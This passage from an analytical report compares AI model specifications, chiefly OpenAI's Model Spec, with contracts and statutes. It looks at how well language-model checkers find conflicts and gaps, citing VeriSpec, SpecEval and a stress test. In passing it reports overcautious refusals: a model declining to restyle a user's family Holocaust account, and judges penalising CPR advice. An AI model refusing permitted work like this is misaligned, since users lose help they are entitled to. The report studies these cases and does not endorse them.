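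| Sample | All five models passed | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues define a frequent violation as a request on which all five models fail. They report that frequent violations are 5 to 13 times more common when disagreement is high. The lower figure compares the last row with the first (5.1% and 1.1%), and the higher figure compares the requests with the most and the least disagreement among OpenAI's models (9.7% and 0.7%).

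Frequent violations are a reasonable place to look for conflicts, because if two rules conflict, every answer breaks one of them and accurate judges would flag all five models. But all five can also fail because they share a flaw or because the judges misread a rule. Zhang and colleagues discuss examples of contradictory and ambiguous rules but don't count how many of the flagged requests exposed a real defect, so the study has no precision figure comparable to VeriSpec's.

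One of the examples may be closer to a missing provision or an unclear boundary than to two incompatible rules. Zhang and colleagues describe a conflict between assuming that users have good intentions and refusing requests that could be dangerous. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI applies the assumption only outside the specific limits on harmful content, so the limits prevail. Zhang and colleagues also note that the section on limits did not list the risks in question.

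The judges also often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and a version of kappa for three judges was a moderate 0.42. The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

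One request shows why the judges differed. An OpenAI model refused to rewrite a user's great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the refusal because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back when a request is against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the Model Spec lets users transform their own material. In the published excerpts, neither judge mentioned the passage the other relied on.

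Xie and colleagues object to using disagreement between models as a sign of a defective text. Models may differ because of their training or ability, and outsiders don't know which edition of the Model Spec a given model was trained on. Models can also resolve a real conflict in the same way, so that no disagreement appears. The objection is strongest for the comparison of all twelve models, since seven came from companies other than OpenAI. It still applies, but less strongly, to the five OpenAI models, whose answers the judges compared with the text. All the models in the 2025 study are now old, so its percentages may not hold for newer ones.

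Other tests treat the specification as correct and measure whether models follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 20 prompts for each of more than 100 statements from three companies' guidelines. When each company's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers, average compliance ranged from 64% for Google to 82% for Anthropic. In a later test, OpenAI found that compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. High compliance on these tests doesn't show that the rules are consistent with each other.

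*SpecEval* exposed one badly worded rule. The Model Spec told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. They followed the narrow wording of the second half of the rule and gave too little weight to its purpose.

### Which failures carry over?

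The table compares the main failures found in legal documents with the evidence for model specifications.

| Failure | Contracts and statutes | Model specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conflicts between distant provisions | Shown, mostly with planted errors | Shown for one document |
| Overlooking text that reconciles two provisions | Shown | Shown for one document |
| Failing to notice a gap | Suggested, mainly by tests on other texts | Not tested |
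| Giving unwarranted assurance | Suggested by tests on related tasks | Suggested |
| Missing broken references and misused terms | Shown | Not tested |

The best evidence on **distant conflicts** is the code case, which every method that read the Model Spec section by section missed. Splitting a specification into sections can therefore hide a conflict, but the case doesn't show that distance causes a model to miss conflicts when it reads the whole document. The test suggested for definitions in contracts, which moves one passage and changes nothing else, could settle that.

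The evidence is strongest for **overlooked reconciling text**. Claude Opus 5, a recent model, made 218 false reports when it didn't have to prove them, even though it had the relevant context. When it had to argue that nothing resolved each conflict, reviewers still rejected eight of its 13 reports.

No study has tested whether models notice gaps when they read a specification. VeriSpec can't find them because it only compares existing rules. The stress test offers an indirect way to find them, by observing what models do without guidance. When a user asked how to build self-defense tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer options and others only refused. The judges accepted every answer, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the Model Spec doesn't say enough about what a good refusal contains.

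A reader of the public text may also be unable to confirm that a rule is missing. OpenAI states that the published version may not include every detail, so the rule could be in an internal policy. Someone checking a statute has the same difficulty when the details are in a separate regulation.

**Unwarranted assurance** is likely, but nobody has measured it directly. At least 143 of VeriSpec's 160 requests produced no report, and a developer who ran the system only once would have received no report of most of the confirmed conflicts. A favorable verdict from a single judge is also weak evidence, because judges disagreed in the stress test. No study has asked a model how confident it is that a specification is consistent, or tested whether a specification's authors read it less carefully after a check reports no conflicts.

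**Broken references and misused terms** could matter too, because the Model Spec has cross-references and definitions. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI defines "user" as a person who uses a product, but adds that the word sometimes means "user or developer". A checker could miss a conflict involving developers if it always applied the narrow meaning, or report a conflict that isn't there if it always applied the broad one.

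## Where does the comparison with legal drafting break down?

A model specification is laid out much like a statute, but it differs in who applies it, how much it leaves to judgment and what happens when two of its rules conflict. Some of these differences affect what a developer can infer from a language model's error rate on contracts or statutes.

### What the documents share

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has most of the parts of a legal document. The October 2025 edition begins with an overview of the company's goals, then defines terms such as "developer" and "user". Rules and exceptions follow, ranked by authority level, with commentary in separate blocks. The overview works like the recitals at the start of some contracts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the overview isn't an instruction to the model but should help when a rule is ambiguous.

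Under the Model Spec, when two messages at the same level of authority conflict, the later one prevails, as a later statute often does. This rule applies only to messages in a conversation. The sections of the Model Spec take effect together, like the clauses of a new contract, so their order doesn't determine which one prevails.

Legal texts and model specifications both rely on open standards. Negligence law judges conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, and one of the Greek laws described earlier requires "appropriate measures" in a "reasonable timeframe". OpenAI tells the model to assume that users' goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". A checker that reports every open standard as a defect will be wrong about both kinds of text.

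Amendments cause similar trouble. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and again on 29 October. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the second revision reorganizes the text around five values, removes most of the detailed style rules and makes controlling side effects a user-level principle. The commentator thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that this principle used to be at the root level.

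That change of level matters because VeriSpec compares only rules of equal authority. By the August counts, if one rule moved from root to user level, VeriSpec would stop comparing it with the other 189 root rules and could compare it with 87 user-level rules. The rule could have new conflicts even if its wording stayed the same. VeriSpec's five confirmed conflicts come from the August edition, so someone would have to check whether they are still in the new one.

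If a checker fails on a statute because the text is long or because it overlooks an exception, we have little reason to expect it to do better on a specification.

### Who settles a conflict?

If two clauses of a contract conflict, a court can decide which prevails, and lawyers can often predict the result. When two rules in a specification conflict, the model has to decide while it is answering a request. The October 2025 edition gives it a procedure:

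1. Collect every instruction that might apply, from the Model Spec and from the conversation.
2. Drop any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranking instruction.
3. Drop any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that seem to be mistakes.
4. Follow the rest.

The procedure works well when the ranks differ. When two rules in the Model Spec have equal rank, the model usually has to rely on the purpose of the situation. The 2026 revision seems to give purpose more weight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should understand what people intend and value, not just follow instructions literally. Thezvi considers the ranking system essentially unchanged.

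In a lawsuit, each side can argue for its own reading of a clause. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should "generally refuse to engage in arguments" about how higher-ranking rules apply to it. This makes it harder for a user to persuade the model to break its rules, but it removes one way to expose a bad reading.

A court's decision can also guide later courts. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle situations its drafters did not foresee. But a model's answer in one conversation sets no precedent for the next, and another model may decide differently. In the 2025 stress test, Zhang and colleagues found that when the guidance was ambiguous, Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to favor emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favor efficiency.

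Some reports of conflict that would be false alarms in a contract are worth acting on in a specification. If a lawyer can show that a specific clause prevails over a general one, a report that the two conflict is usually a false alarm. A careful reader may reconcile two rules in a specification just as easily, but a model may not. Precision figures from legal texts therefore understate the share of reports about a specification that are worth acting on. They don't show how many of those reports describe genuine conflicts, because no court can settle that question for a specification.

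### Tensions that the writers intended

A contradiction in a contract is usually an accident, whereas some tensions in a specification are deliberate. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its goals "can sometimes conflict". The five values in the 2026 revision are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Thezvi calls them "frequently in conflict" and says the Model Spec is necessarily about trade-offs.

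OpenAI handles some tensions with a firm rule and others with a list of considerations. The October 2025 edition of its model specification forbids the model to go beyond the tasks the user has approved, even if that seems to be in the user's interest, and adds that "no exceptions apply". The guidance on side effects instead lists things to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to the goal. The model has to balance these against finishing the task quickly and well.

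A checker should report a conflict when two firm rules can't both be followed. It shouldn't report a tension between caution and speed, because the guidance exists to manage it. The authority level doesn't show whether a passage is a firm rule or guidance, since both kinds appeared at the root level in the 2025 edition.

Some tensions are unintended, though. OpenAI aims for rules that are "fully consistent with one another", and wants the text to point out likely conflicts and explain how to resolve them. For example, the section on lying mentions a possible conflict with the section on warmth, and tells the model to be polite but to avoid white lies that amount to flattery and harm the user's interests. Reporting a conflict is more useful when the text doesn't explain how to resolve it.

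The difference between a firm rule and a consideration often depends on a word such as "must", "should" or "may". Xie and colleagues kept the rules in ordinary English because translating them into a formal language tends to lose these distinctions. A logic-based tool like ContractCheck might therefore treat a consideration as a strict requirement and report a contradiction that isn't there.

Deliberate tension is probably a bigger problem for a checker reading Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 revision widened the gap. Honesty and kindness, for example, can favor different answers even when an acceptable answer exists. VeriSpec reports a conflict only if no answer satisfies both rules, so it might find very few conflicts in a document about character, even if the document's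 guidance is unclear.

Models also tend to avoid ranking values in the abstract. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs from a list of 16 values. Earlier researchers had drawn the list from Claude's constitution, the Model Spec and similar principles. The models could choose one value, call the two equal or answer "depends". Depending on the model, they chose neither value in 48% to 100% of comparisons.

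A checker can often sensibly answer "depends", but it will dismiss real conflicts if it does so too readily, and raise many false alarms if it treats every trade-off as a defect. A witness situation gives the checker something more definite to judge.

Some tensions in model specifications are deliberate, so false-alarm rates from legal documents are probably too low for specifications, especially for one about character. No measured rate confirms this, because Xie and colleagues did not count how many of the false alarms in their tests concerned intended trade-offs.

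### Worked examples as well as rules

In one example in the October 2025 edition, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The approved answer begins by saying that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. A flat "no" is a violation, because the user might be a parent with a child listening. A reader with only a general rule about honesty could easily have chosen the flat "no".

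Examples can therefore decide how a rule applies. OpenAI usually gives both an approved answer and a violation, often for a borderline request. It keeps the number of examples small, so each one may matter a lot.

Thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 revision have "overdetermined answers", meaning that there are more than enough reasons for the approved answer. Such an example doesn't show which rule prevails when two rules point to different answers. A checker could still cite it as proof that the document resolves a conflict, and a human reviewer might accept this without noticing that the example is too easy.

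VeriSpec uses examples to interpret the rules but doesn't treat the examples as rules. It can dismiss a conflict because of an example, but its definition of an inconsistency doesn't cover an example that contradicts a rule or another example. Suppose a later edition approved the cautious answer about the tooth fairy but condemned a similar one about Santa Claus. VeriSpec would not compare the two examples, and a model learning from both would have to infer why one answer was approved and the other condemned.

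A language model's recall on contradictory contract clauses does little to predict how well it would spot a contradictory example in a specification.

### Conflicts that appear only in unusual requests

A contract usually concerns one deal between known parties, so a lawyer can list most of the events that matter, such as late payment or early termination, and read the clauses with each in mind. A specification has to cover almost anything a user might ask. One of VeriSpec's reports depends on a case where a developer wants only a translation of a false sentence about Canberra, and few people would think of that case while reading either rule.

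Generating requests automatically helps, but it covers only a small part of what is possible. The stress test used 150,000 pairs drawn from 3,307 values:

- possible pairs = 3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471
- share drawn ≤ 150,000 / 5,466,471 ≈ 2.7%

More than 97% of the possible pairs therefore had no request of their own. Even for the pairs that did, a different request might have exposed a different problem.

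OpenAI expects to keep finding cases that its Model Spec doesn't cover. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the spec as a living document that changes partly as the company finds "new cases that require specification". Legislatures face the same difficulty. The conflict in the US rules on selling a home, for example, appears only when one spouse qualifies in full and the other does not. The difference is one of degree, because a tax rule covers a much narrower range of situations than a specification for a general-purpose assistant.

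Recall measured on planted legal errors probably overstates the share of real conflicts a checker would find in a specification. A tester who plants a contradiction usually has in mind a case that reveals it, but some real conflicts show up only in situations nobody has thought of. Planting more errors won't show how many of these a checker misses, because testers can't plant a conflict that depends on a case they haven't imagined.

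### What happens after training

A contradiction in a contract matters when a party relies on one of the conflicting clauses. A contradiction in a model specification can matter before then, because developers use the text to guide training. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behavior the company wants, not how to produce it. Two conflicting rules might teach a model to behave inconsistently, or they might have no effect if training never involved a situation where both applied.

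A consistent text doesn't guarantee consistent behavior. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest edition or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), by Buyl and colleagues, examines what happens when the text is unclear and someone has to decide which of two answers is better. According to a summary by Mahajan and colleagues, contradictions and gaps leave annotators and training algorithms with substantial discretion over how to rank a model's answers. Judges have discretion too, but they usually publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn them. An annotator's choice may influence the model without leaving a trace in the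 specification. A conflict report can therefore be useful even if every model answers the same way, because it shows where someone other than the specification's writers may have made the decision.

Corrections also take effect differently in contracts and model specifications. If the parties to the sample agreement delete clause 7, the 30-day period in clause 3 governs from then on. But under the October 2025 edition, a model should follow the edition it was trained on and ignore later ones. A correction therefore reaches users only when OpenAI trains a model on the new text.

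Adding a ranking may not be enough either. In a second experiment, Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions and gave it moral dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. They cite an earlier study in which similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values, but by only about 4% with six values based on the Model Spec. These experiments changed only the prompts, not the training, so they are weak evidence about what a corrected specification would do.

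None of this makes a conflict easier or harder to find in the text, so it gives no reason to adjust the recall or precision measured on legal documents. But it makes legal severity ratings uninformative for specifications, because Spellbook could rate an error by its effect on the parties, while the effect of a conflict in a specification depends on what the model learned.

### When the checker already knows the text

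A model that checks a specification may have been trained on that document, which is unlikely for a private contract. OpenAI has released the Model Spec into the public domain, so other companies may have trained their models on it too.

Familiarity with a specification could help a checker recall an exception in a distant section, but it could also cause the checker to miss a defect. If someone deleted the exception by mistake, the model might supply it from memory and report no problem, much as models can often guess a missing contract term. A model trained to resolve two rules in a particular way might also fail to flag that the text doesn't explain how.

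The VeriSpec study provides a little indirect evidence. Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced "similar findings" to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but they give no figures, so we can't tell whether Astra missed different conflicts. A model could also recognize the rest of the wording despite the invented names.

The stress test adds little. When judging answers from OpenAI's models, OpenAI's o3 was about as strict as Gemini 2.5 Pro and less strict than Claude 4 Sonnet. None of the judges was looking for defects in the text.

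Neither study was designed to test the effect of familiarity, so its size and direction are unclear. Error rates on legal texts can't help us estimate it, except perhaps where a model has already seen the contracts in a public test set.

A direct test would use the Model Spec and an invented specification of similar length and difficulty. The tester would delete the same number of exceptions from each, so that pairs of rules conflict, and give both documents to models from OpenAI and other companies. If OpenAI's models did as well as the others on the invented document but missed more of the new conflicts in the Model Spec, familiarity with the Model Spec would be the likely cause. The tester would have to keep the invented document private, or later models might be trained on it too.
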